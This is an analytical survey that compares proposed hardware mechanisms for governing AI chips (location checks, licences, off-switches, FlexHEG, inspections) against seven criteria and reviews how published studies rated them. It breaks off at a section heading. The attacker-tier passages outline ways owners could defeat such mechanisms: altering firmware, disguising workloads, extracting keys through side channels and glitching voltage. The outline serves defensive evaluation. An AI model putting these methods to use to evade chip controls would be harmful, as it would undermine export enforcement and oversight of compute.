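# Criteria for assessing and comparing AI chip governance mechanisms

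## What is being compared and what the criteria mean

AI chips are specialised processors, housed mostly in data centres, that developers use to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip's hardware or firmware that reports on or limits how or where the chip is used. Researchers have proposed many such mechanisms, including a check on a chip's location, a licence the owner must renew, and circuits that stop the chip when permission runs out. The proposals differ in price, in how easily an owner could defeat them and in how soon they could work, so a government choosing among them needs a way to compare them.

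The demand for such functions arises because officials lack information about exported chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that once a chip has left the exporter, neither the seller nor the US Department of Commerce can reliably find out who holds it or how they use it. Exporters check their buyers against a blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Because officials cannot tell harmless users from harmful ones after the sale, the licensing rules apply to every chip above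 a certain performance level.

Little of this had changed by the summer of 2026. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as still having a small budget and outdated technology. BIS's records show cumulative shipments rather than the chips now in a given building.

There is a similar gap in what regulators can verify about how chips are used. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but regulators depend on the developer's own figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the US or the UK. Mechanisms that aren't on the chip might also help close these gaps. Inspectors, for example, can find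 out where chips are, so a fair comparison includes inspections.

### The building blocks

Most of the proposals reuse security features that chips already have for commercial reasons. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip, and the manufacturer can often update it after sale. A chip with secure boot checks at start-up that its firmware has the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, and does not start without it. The manufacturer makes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Many devices also have rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an old firmware version with a known vulnerability.

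A chip can also have its own private key, which the manufacturer fuses into the silicon and which should never leave the chip. The key allows attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity or state and a remote party checks the signature. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter the code and data inside it. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has fused keys, secure boot, attestation and a trusted execution environment.

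Manufacturers designed these features mainly to protect the owner's data and models from outsiders. But a governance mechanism has to treat the owner, who has physical access to the chip, as a possible attacker. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore call for retesting the existing components under that assumption before anyone relies on them.

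### The five options

Delay-based location verification limits where a chip can be by timing its replies. A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space and about 200 in glass fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or 1,000 if the signal travelled by fibre. Each server's measurement defines a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the precision at somewhere between 10 and 1,000 kilometres. That may be precise enough to tell whether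 a chip is in China. GPS is far more precise under good conditions, but anyone can fake a GPS position for about $200, and the satellite signal often fails to get through data-centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out.

Offline licensing makes a chip's full performance depend on a licence that runs out. A regulator or manufacturer digitally signs each licence for one chip and a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature and meters its own activity (clock cycles are a convenient measure), then slows down or stops once it has used up the allowance. A running number on each licence keeps the owner from using it twice. All this could run in firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that adding it to existing chips would take one year, provided they have signed firmware,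 rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has these features.

An embedded off-switch builds the licence check into the chip's circuitry in thousands of places. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading small circuits called security blocks across the chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs to work. At power-on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number for one-time use (a nonce), the owner passes it to the authority, and the authority returns a licence valid only for that nonce. The block verifies the licence and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation until it reaches zero and the operation stops. To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without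 damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip. They have to be included in the design before the chip is made. Ansari places the idea among those that still lack a working prototype.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would use a separate guarantee processor to check that an AI chip's use follows agreed rules. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), proposed that nobody should be able to bypass the check without ruining the device, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without retooling the hardware. In the more detailed design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the guarantee processor reads data from the AI chip and tests it against the rules, such as a ceiling on the computation in one training run. It then signs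 a certificate, which the developer can show to others without handing over the model. A secure enclosure protects the hardware. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering afterwards is enough to verify what a developer has done, but guaranteeing a promise about future use requires one that permanently disables the chip when somebody breaks in.

On-site inspection is the alternative that needs no new function on the chip. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company sends its export licence, a rack map and a list of serial numbers in advance. Inspectors from BIS, or BIS-accredited auditors, then compare a random sample of chips with the list, take photographs and file a report. A determined smuggler can fool them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged conspiracy to smuggle chips to China, in which non-working replicas with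 manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers replaced servers that had already gone. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check whether the equipment runs. They also suggest attestation from a powered-on chip as stronger confirmation than a sticker, which means inspection works better with some hardware support.

Many comparisons include two further mechanisms. Limits on chip-to-chip bandwidth restrict how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside an approved group, to keep buyers from joining chips into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. On-chip compute metering counts the work a chip does and signs the total, so that a regulator can check the total a developer reports.

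### The seven criteria

Published rating schemes use different column headings. The seven criteria below cover a mechanism's weaknesses and the burdens it places on others, and each has a unit in which it could in principle be measured.

| Criterion | Question | Possible unit |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to tampering | What would an owner with the chip in hand have to spend to disable the mechanism or falsify its reports? | Dollars per chip defeated, plus the one-off cost of developing the attack |
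| Performance loss | How much less permitted work does the chip do? | Percentage of throughput lost on a stated workload, stoppages included |
| Cost | What do design, manufacture and operation add, and who pays? | Dollars per chip, or percentage of data-centre cost |
| Privacy | What do outsiders learn about the chip's user? | Items of data disclosed; for location, a radius in kilometres |
| Trust | On whose honesty and competence does each party depend? | Number of parties any one of whom could break or abuse the mechanism |
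| Retrofit | Can chips already made or sold receive it? | Percentage of the installed base, meaning all the chips in use at a given time |
| Time to deployment | When will it work on enough chips to matter? | Months to first use, then years until a stated share of chips has it |

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-resistant if attacking it costs more than some attackers, though not all, can afford. They call it tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice that an attack has happened. A tamper-responsive device (they write "tamper-respondent") acts when it detects an attack, for example by deleting its keys. It also matters whether an attack's cost is one-off or recurs for each chip. An attack that took a laboratory a week per chip would be of little use to a smuggler with ten thousand chips, whereas a software flaw that cost a million dollars to find and nothing to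 reuse would let the smuggler compromise them all.

Performance loss includes interruptions. If each chip's tamper sensor raises a false alarm once every ten years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day, and each might halt a training run. Assessing cost requires a threshold as well as a unit. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase would be a significant burden at 1 to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation requires the mechanism, and 20% if the mechanism has high-level backing.

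Privacy and trust are separate criteria, and a mechanism can do well on one and badly on the other. The nonces sent out by a chip with an embedded off-switch disclose nothing about what the owner is computing, but whoever holds the signing keys can halt every such chip by declining to issue licences. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, which would reduce the dependence on any one of them without changing what the chip discloses.

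Retrofit and time to deployment are also separate criteria. A firmware update might reach chips already in service within months, while a plug-in device for those chips could take years to develop.

### Effectiveness, and how the criteria conflict

Effectiveness, a separate criterion, is whether a mechanism that works as designed achieves its purpose. A location check that works correctly can still miss a diversion, because chips in a crate or warehouse aren't connected to any landmark server. It also doesn't stop a prohibited customer from renting computing time over the internet on a chip that is at its declared location. Bandwidth limits may be even less effective. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but if the methods scale up, developers could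 get around even a tamper-proof limit.

The literature also uses "effectiveness" more broadly. Avellar and Grunewald, who rate it separately from maturity and from the access a check requires, count a mechanism as useful if it makes evasion harder or more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. This works for a single overall verdict, but a comparison that has a separate column for tampering would count the same weakness twice, so the narrower meaning is safer. The narrower meaning also makes it clearer that the mechanisms have different purposes. A location check gives officials information but leaves the chip running, whereas an off-switch can stop the chip, so the location check is not necessarily the better choice just because it costs less.

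Even among mechanisms with the same purpose, one that does better on one criterion often does worse on another. An example is the choice between software and a sealed enclosure for checking what a chip has computed. Software that runs in a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor can reach compatible chips that customers already own, and it is the quickest option Petrie and Aarne consider. But an owner can run other software without the checks, so it can support a claim about past work but cannot prevent forbidden work. It is probably also insecure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access.

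A guarantee processor built into the chip or its circuit board, with an enclosure around it, would be much harder to alter, but manufacturers can't add it to chips that have already left the factory. The same authors estimate that chips with the built-in version would displace the others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. The enclosure must also let out the heat of a processor that draws hundreds of watts, and it can keep technicians from repairing what is inside. O'Gara and colleagues warn that every delay adds to the pool of chips sold without any such mechanism. To avoid waiting for the hardware, Petrie and Aarne propose using the software for international verification while engineers develop the built-in version, and backing it up with tamper evidence, extra sensors and national intelligence agencies that watch for cheating.

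## How published studies have rated the mechanisms

Researchers have been rating these mechanisms since January 2024 but have not agreed on a scale. In the earlier studies, authors mostly compared a few options in words, and one of the options was often their own. By April 2026, Ansari had rated twenty mechanisms on a single "feasibility" scale, but it combines several of the seven criteria. The results are also hard to compare because some authors were assessing what a government could use next year, and others what an international treaty would need.

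### The first comparisons, 2024

Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, published a working paper in January 2024. Its subtitle, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from two entries on the US export control list, 3A090 and 4A090. Ansari takes two designs from the paper. One is a version of offline licensing that cuts a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its computing performance. The other, Fixed Set, is a version of the limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth.

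Kulp and colleagues reasoned largely from existing products. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power use, so a designer could add logic that compares a count with a maximum set by the licence. They also compared offline licensing to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that turns on processor features customers have bought. But they found that the H100's protections don't defend the processor's operation against physical attack, and they called for more research on mechanisms in an adversary's possession. Their evidence is therefore much stronger on whether engineers could build a licence check than on whether the check would withstand attack by the chip's owner.

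In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers consider how much protection a chip needs in a given setting. They distinguish between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and propose raising the level of protection in stages. The first stage could be a firmware update that ties an exported chip to the terms of its export licence, as an extra precaution for shipments to places where diversion is likely. Tamper-evident hardware could follow, and might be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Fully tamper-proof hardware would make visits less necessary.

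Grading protection by setting shows where unfinished versions could still be used, which a pass-or-fail rating would not. It doesn't help a government choose between a location check and a licence, but Aarne, Fist and Withers don't really intend it to. They want every high-performance data-centre chip to have a single hardened security module that would block the chip unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. The same module could enforce different rules.

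They conclude that much of the required functionality is already widely deployed. As evidence, they note that iPhones refuse unauthorised applications, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and some multiplayer games use a security chip to catch cheats. They don't expect the current commercial versions to withstand a hostile owner, and they recommend red-teaming (paid or invited attacks by friendly experts) and a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in current AI chips. They also suggest that the Department of Commerce grant export licences for different regions according to a chip's security features, so a chip's rating would determine where a company could sell it.

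Brass and Aarne's location study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compares three ways of locating a chip in a table that lists advantages and limitations but gives no scores. A chip can calculate its own position from outside signals such as GPS and report it, to within about 3 metres in good conditions. It can report which cell towers or wifi routers are in range, which locates it to within about 50 to 500 metres but typically requires adding an antenna. Or servers can time its replies, which probably requires no new hardware on the chip but needs a well-distributed network of secure landmark servers.

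Brass and Aarne recommend timing, the least precise of the three methods, because the other two have a long record of manipulation and because a radius of hundreds of kilometres can still be good enough for export enforcement. They state no weights, but their reasoning implies that a method must first resist false reports from an owner with a reason to cheat, and that extra precision counts for little if it can't. This order would change for a more timid owner. They think the more precise methods are probably secure enough for a company that is under strict supervision and badly fears being caught.

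They also split the task in two and rate the parts differently. They think the ability to confirm that a chip is outside a restricted country is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, and they illustrate it with real network timings in a case study of Japan and China. Finding a chip anywhere in the world, with no prior information about its location, still has several unsolved problems. Most later ratings give "location verification" a single grade, which hides this difference.

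### Requirements set by the designers, 2025

Authors tended to set requirements for designs that nobody had built. The early FlexHEG outline described above, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argues that governments can impose safety rules only if they can assure each other that no credible effort to break those rules could succeed. Resistance to tampering is therefore a minimum requirement, because a mechanism that is cheap and protects privacy would still fail if a determined state could get round it.

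The following year's series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which includes Petrie and Aarne's technical study, sets three main goals for a FlexHEG, which should be auditable, highly secure and deployable by 2027. Auditability belongs under trust because it lets outsiders check the design for themselves. The goals conflict. According to Ansari, the designers are confident that some variant is technically feasible, but they accept that early versions may lack some security and some of the more sophisticated rules, and that high physical security could take several years. In April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack. The 2027 date now looks realistic only for a reduced version, perhaps one that runs largely in software.

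Goals of this kind are useful for judging a design, but designers set them and can choose ones their design is likely to meet. A similar problem arises when inventors compare a new design with their own earlier one. Petrie calls the embedded off-switch "significantly more secure" than Petrie's earlier firmware-based off-switch because an attacker would face thousands of security blocks instead of a few single points of failure. The argument is reasonable, but it is based on a design on paper, and the firmware version would be much faster to deploy, which was the reason for proposing it.

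O'Gara and colleagues drew on a broader range of people for their study, which grew out of a workshop in August 2024. For each mechanism, it discusses feasibility, possible attacks and open questions. The study is useful for comparison largely because its definitions, quoted earlier, grade a device by how much an attack costs and whether an inspector would notice it. A buyer could write those definitions into a specification, which would not be practical with a rating such as "feasible".

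The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) assesses possible international agreements and treats mechanisms as parts of a larger scheme. It concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes combines narrow-purpose verification hardware installed in the data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can run computations without exposing private data. It rates the prospects as much worse for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed regulation.

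The Oxford estimate of "within a few years" sounds far more optimistic than Ansari's estimate of six to eight years or more for the critical on-chip mechanisms, but the two may be compatible. Technicians can install hardware in a building without waiting for a new generation of AI chips to replace the old one, and the Oxford estimate is explicitly conditional on serious effort. The comparison also shows how much the ratings depend on which mechanisms a study includes, since a list of on-chip mechanisms omits equipment that sits beside the chips.

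### Twenty mechanisms on one scale

Of these studies, Ansari's taxonomy comes closest to a full scorecard. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, objected that policy papers describe every proposal at the same level of abstraction, as though on-chip meters were as well established as billing records. To correct this, Ansari reviewed policy papers from 2022 to 2026 and engineering work on hardware security, collected every hardware-level proposal and merged those that overlapped. Seven of the resulting mechanisms monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules.

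The ratings adapt technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from a basic idea at level 1 to a proven working system at level 9. Ansari reduces the nine steps to four:

- *currently deployable* (levels 7 to 9): functional prototypes or production systems exist;
- *near-term* (4 to 6): the mechanism needs engineering effort but no fundamental research;
- *requires R&D* (2 and 3): it is technically plausible but has no working prototype;
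- *speculative* (1): it is a concept with no clear route to implementation.

Each rating reflects the most advanced state that anyone has publicly documented. Where sources disagreed about readiness, Ansari took the more conservative view.

Workload classification tries to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Researchers have built classifiers that identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but they measured this in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on workloads disguised to look like something else. Ansari therefore rates the mechanism as currently deployable with cooperative users and near-term against evasive ones. In the text of the study, nine of the twenty mechanisms receive a split rating like this.

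The table below gives the results for the mechanisms introduced in the previous section. The last column gives the setting for which Ansari singles out each mechanism in the discussion.

| Mechanism | Ansari's feasibility rating | Setting it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | Multilateral treaty |
| Location tracking | Near-term in software; requires R&D if built into hardware with strong tamper resistance | Bilateral agreement |
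| Attestation backed by a renewable licence | Near-term on existing commercial security features; requires R&D to resist a hostile government | Bilateral agreement |
| On-chip compute metering | Requires R&D | Multilateral treaty |
| Embedded off-switch | Requires R&D | Multilateral treaty |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Multilateral treaty |
| On-chip bandwidth limits | Speculative | None |

Ansari's summary table lists location tracking only as a near-term software mechanism. It omits the tamper-resistant hardware version, which the text rates as requiring R&D, so someone who reads only the table could conclude that tamper-resistant tracking is also feasible in the near term.

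Metering computation on a chip is rated "requires R&D" on the four-step scale, but Ansari's comparison of three ways to do it is more informative than the rating. Adapting the H100's existing performance counters would cost least because the hardware is already there. It would also be the weakest option against a cheating owner, because manufacturers designed the counters for debugging and people can access them through firmware. A guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to harden, but the metering would then depend entirely on one component, and nobody has published how passing all the chip's data through it would affect performance. Spreading security blocks across the chip avoids dependence on a single component but leaves each block physically exposed. Ansari suggests the counters for near-term domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international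 verification.

The conservative rule matters because Ansari's sources disagree, sometimes completely. According to the CNAS report, much of the functionality needed for on-chip governance is already on chips in wide use. Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". Both descriptions are fair if the first refers to the components and the second to a complete system that an unwilling owner can't defeat. Ansari's split rating for attestation backed by a licence reflects both.

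But Ansari does not apply the rule evenly. On physical inspection, Ansari reports that Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdles, while Wasil and colleagues think some additional research is necessary. Brundage and colleagues regard the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, as not yet feasible. On the more conservative view, inspection would be near-term at best, but Ansari rates it currently deployable. That rating is defensible for ordinary visits of the kind export inspectors already make. However, rivals signing a treaty would want the more demanding audits, and Ansari gives inspection its main role in treaties.

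### The readiness gap

Ansari then rates how well the mechanisms suit four political settings: regulation inside one country, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty with its own verification body, and voluntary action by industry. To be rated a "strong fit", a mechanism must be technically appropriate and workable within the setting's institutions. The other grades are "applicable with caveats" and "limited applicability".

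Domestic regulation comes out well supplied. A government can require cloud companies to keep billing and usage records, check their customers' identities and report large training runs, using systems that mostly exist. Agreements between two states would rely on location tracking, attestation, export controls and control of chipmaking equipment. The core of a treaty, in Ansari's account, would be on-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG verification, physical inspection, hardware off-switches and supply-chain controls. (In a proof of training, a developer saves snapshots of a model as it learns, and a verifier reruns some of the steps to see whether they lead from one snapshot to the next.)

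Four of those six require R&D, meaning that nobody has a working prototype. The study's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also among the least mature. The exceptions are inspection, which Ansari rates as deployable, and supply-chain controls, which governments already partly operate by restricting exports of lithography machines. A treaty could therefore begin with inspectors and trade records, but it would at first lack technical evidence about what the chips had computed.

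The pattern has a plausible explanation. A domestic regulator has legal power over the companies it regulates, so ordinary records backed by penalties can be enough. A treaty body needs evidence that a government can't forge, even though that government owns the chips, controls access to the building and may have written the records. Chipmakers have had little commercial reason to develop ways of producing such evidence, because their security features serve the customer.

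The two sets of ratings behind this finding are not independent, since Ansari says that the grades for fit already draw on the analysis of feasibility. This overlap should make the finding less likely, because immaturity would tend to lower a mechanism's grade for fit, yet four immature mechanisms still reached the treaty core. A more serious concern is that one person made both sets of judgements. Another rater might decide that frequent inspections and installed monitoring equipment could meet most of a treaty's needs, as the Oxford scheme partly suggests, which would narrow the gap.

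Ansari adds that governments can require a mechanism in every leading chip only while a few companies make them all, and that other countries, above all China, are working to build their own capacity. Ansari estimates that this period will end in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Under the CNAS estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, a programme that began in April 2026 would be widely deployed between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. That would probably be too late in the pessimistic scenario. Ansari describes the events that would end this period but doesn't derive either year, so the overlap is better treated as a reason to start early than as a forecast.

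Ansari recommends that governments fund research on metering, proof of training, FlexHEG verification and hardware-enforced licensing because these mechanisms are still immature. Ansari also warns against passing laws that assume such mechanisms exist, since unenforceable mandates damage a regulator's credibility.

### What "feasible" covers

Ansari's scale is meant to measure technical readiness, but the ratings often depend on factors other than technology. For example, checking the identity of cloud customers is technically straightforward for any one provider. Ansari rates it near-term rather than deployable because a customer whom one provider turns away can go to another, and no institution exists to coordinate the providers.

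Ansari rates remote disablement, in which an authority stops a chip by withholding its licence, as "requires R&D" technically and "speculative" politically. The political rating reflects the criterion of trust, and is low because the mechanism would give power to whichever government controlled the licences. The ratings for location tracking and attestation each have two halves, which differ in resistance to tampering. Because readiness levels describe how far development has got, every rating also roughly implies a time to deployment.

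This is convenient for a reader who wants one word per mechanism, but in a scorecard with separate columns it leads to the same double counting as the broad sense of "effectiveness". Remote disablement, for example, would lose points for political distrust under both feasibility and trust. When a rating is split, someone building a scorecard can fix this by using the technical half for the readiness column and moving the reason for the other half to the column where it belongs. For a rating that isn't split, such as the one for customer checks, they have to go back to the study's text.

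Ansari acknowledges that the study doesn't address the mechanisms' economic costs, including chip area, power consumption and manufacturing complexity, or model who would support or oppose them. A mechanism can therefore be rated "currently deployable" even if it is too expensive to use widely. Inspection may be the clearest example, since Ansari calls it labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring, but neither weakness affects its feasibility rating.

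### A menu for the coming year

Avellar and Grunewald took the opposite approach to Ansari. They wanted a guide for officials who enforce export controls now, so they considered only methods that could be implemented in about a year, and selected among those for feasibility, cost-effectiveness and likely value to enforcement. Because they think BIS would still be underfunded with the $450 million the administration has requested for it for fiscal year 2027, they favour methods that use existing technology and private companies and don't need many more government staff.

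The summary lists five methods. On-site inspection, remote video inspection and delay-based location checks establish where chips are. Enhanced know-your-customer checks, which search corporate filings for hidden owners, establish who is buying them. An exporter can test what the chips are for by comparing the customer's declaration with public information about the customer's business. Only the delay-based checks use a function on the chip.

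Avellar and Grunewald compare these methods qualitatively. They regard inspections as effective but costly and slow, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video checks take fewer resources, but a smuggler can stage a scene or generate a false feed with AI. A delay-based check is relatively cheap and gives nearly continuous information once a chip is running. Customer checks work before a sale but can't monitor anything afterwards. No method is clearly best, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend a sequence in which cheap location checks cover many chips and an anomaly triggers a video call or a visit.

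This sequence is sensible, and a ranked list would have missed it. If inspections ranked second, a government might drop them, even though they are useful for following up on the cheaper check. The menu also records who could carry out each method: BIS, the exporter, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS. Nobody has set up the accreditation system yet, so methods that depend on outside auditors may need a new institution as well as a technology within the year.

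The one-year limit is a minimum requirement on time to deployment, so it excludes embedded off-switches and hardware FlexHEGs before they are compared on security or privacy. Their exclusion is therefore not evidence about their merits. The remaining methods detect violations, as the study notes, and BIS would still have to investigate and punish them.

### Who does the rating

The people who rate these mechanisms have often designed them too. Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report (2024), produced with IAPS, and the IAPS location study. He also helped design FlexHEG, both in the 2025 technical study and in the interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Petrie proposed the firmware and embedded off-switches. Petrie and Kulp, the lead author at RAND, both co-wrote the ten-author study by O'Gara and colleagues.

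In a field this small, some overlap between the people who design mechanisms and those who rate them is hard to avoid. Designers usually know a design's weak points best, and Petrie's paper on the off-switch includes a long list of possible attacks on it. But the overlap means that a second favourable rating adds less to the first. Ansari had no part in these designs, but had to work largely from the designers' own papers. The near-term rating for location tracking relies on Brass and Aarne, the development times come from Aarne, Fist and Withers, and the circuit sizes for the off-switch are Petrie's. Ansari asks readers to treat such figures as reported estimates that nobody has independently verified. Avellar and Grunewald, at IAPS, also find delay-based checks ready for use, which adds some support, but less than if three separate teams had each tested a system.

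Ansari sometimes disagrees with the designers. For example, Petrie treats the chip area taken up by the security blocks as negligible, but Ansari thinks space looks tight once designers add the usual defences against physical attack. An engineer could settle this by designing a block with those defences and measuring its area.

Neither Ansari's taxonomy nor the published findings of CNAS, IAPS, and Avellar and Grunewald state how much weight each criterion should have, but their selection rules imply weights. Brass and Aarne put resistance to false reports ahead of precision, and Avellar and Grunewald put faster mechanisms ahead of any that take longer than a year. Because these weights are not given as numbers, a reader with different priorities cannot adjust them and has to redo the comparison.

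Ansari also says that the ratings come from one author's reading, not from a formal survey of experts or an independent review of readiness. It is therefore unknown whether a second engineer, given the same papers and the same four steps, would rate the mechanisms the same way. Disagreements seem most likely over the boundary between "near-term" and "requires R&D", because it depends on whether the remaining work counts as engineering or research, which is debatable for mechanisms such as multi-chip attestation.

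Researchers have used a more careful procedure for other AI policies. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 US-based experts evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures in early 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which panel members give ratings over several rounds and can reconsider after seeing the group's answers. Over three rounds, the experts became more sceptical about whether most of the options were feasible or desirable. This shows that first impressions of feasibility can shift, though it doesn't prove that the later ratings were better, because a panel can share a mistake. The chip ratings above that come from a single author or team are first impressions in this sense.

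### The studies against the seven criteria

The table covers five works. For four of them, it draws on the published findings, summary or stated goals, where a policymaker is likely to look first. The full studies discuss more. For instance, Petrie and Aarne propose the cost thresholds given earlier. "Rated" means a work places options or versions at different levels, in words or on a scale. "Required" means it sets a level an option must reach. "Mentioned" means it discusses the criterion without doing either. Performance loss receives the least attention, since none of the five works rates it and only Ansari mentions it.

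| Criterion | CNAS, findings | IAPS location study, summary | FlexHEG, headline goals | Ansari, full study | Avellar and Grunewald, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to tampering | Rated, by stage of protection | Rated, as resistance to false reports | Required | Rated, but inside feasibility | Rated, for video against visits |
| Performance loss | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Mentioned | Omitted |
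| Cost | Mentioned, as development effort | Mentioned, for the whole system | Omitted | Mentioned | Rated, in words |
| Privacy | Mentioned | Mentioned | Omitted | Mentioned | Mentioned, as intrusiveness |
| Trust | Mentioned | Mentioned | Required, as auditability | Rated for remote disablement, inside feasibility | Mentioned, as who carries out the check |
| Retrofit | Mentioned | Rated, as need for new hardware | Omitted | Mentioned | Mentioned |
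| Time to deployment | Mentioned, with an estimate | Mentioned | Required, by 2027 | Rated, as readiness | Required, about one year |

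## Judging resistance to tampering and false reporting

Whether a chip is tamper-proof depends on who might attack it. O'Gara and colleagues use the term only for protections that no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat. The same enclosure could therefore be tamper-proof in an agreement with a cloud company but inadequate in a treaty between rival states. False reporting needs equally careful assessment, because an owner may leave the chip intact and falsify the reports a regulator receives.

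### Naming the attacker

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. One tier is commercial actors, who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties and mostly attack a mechanism's logic. They might alter the firmware where secure boot is weak, restructure their workloads so that a classifier doesn't recognise them as AI training, or exploit a flaw in the licence check. Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle deal with these attacks, since high-end chips already have some form of signed firmware and secure boot.

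Well-resourced non-state actors in a country whose authorities leave them alone can also attack the hardware, but only selectively. Using commercially available tools, they could infer a secret key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its voltage so that a licence check malfunctions. Makers of smart cards and payment terminals have developed defences against such attacks, but these require extra chip area, power and design effort.

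States have access to the kind of laboratory chipmakers use to investigate faulty chips, where engineers can open a chip's package, probe its wiring and edit its circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A backdoor that a state inserts during design, manufacture or packaging is a more serious danger, because every chip in the production run would have it.

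These tiers rank attackers by ability, but it also matters whether they mind being caught. The CNAS report therefore distinguishes covertly from openly adversarial settings, and Petrie and Aarne show that the need for secrecy affects how many people an attacker can use. A company breaking domestic rules would probably confide in only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers (although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud). A state secretly cheating on a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. If it openly abandoned the treaty, it could assign thousands and would no longer need to hide the traces.

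### Two tests, and the number of chips

Ansari derives a different test for each kind of attacker. Evasion should cost commercial and non-state actors more than compliance. States can afford almost any attack on a single chip, so their attacks should leave evidence. Inspectors might find it by examining the device or cutting a sample chip open, or officials might notice an inconsistency in a register of chips.

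The cost test is harder to pass for export controls than for domestic rules. A company that can get a licence saves only the fee and the paperwork by cheating. A prohibited buyer can't get the chips legally, so evasion has to cost about as much as the chips are worth to that buyer.

It also has to cost that much for each chip. If an attack costs F dollars to develop and m dollars to carry out on each chip, using it on N chips costs F/N + m per chip. If F is $2 million and m is $5,000, an attacker with 100 chips pays $25,000 per chip, but one with 10,000 chips pays only $5,200. If the attack also ruins one $30,000 chip in five, the loss adds $7,500 to the cost of each chip that survives.

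The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on their goal. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing data may require breaking into a single device, whereas escaping a licensing scheme may require modifying thousands or millions.

Ansari's view that chip-by-chip attacks don't scale is plausible for circuit editing, but not for all physical work. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. If a technician can exploit a mechanism's weakness with a simple, repeatable change to the board, a factory could do so at scale. O'Gara and colleagues suggest designing components to check each other's identity and not work in new combinations. They also note that AI chips last only about three years, so an attack soon loses its value if the manufacturer fixes the flaw in the next generation.

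### What formal security evaluation offers

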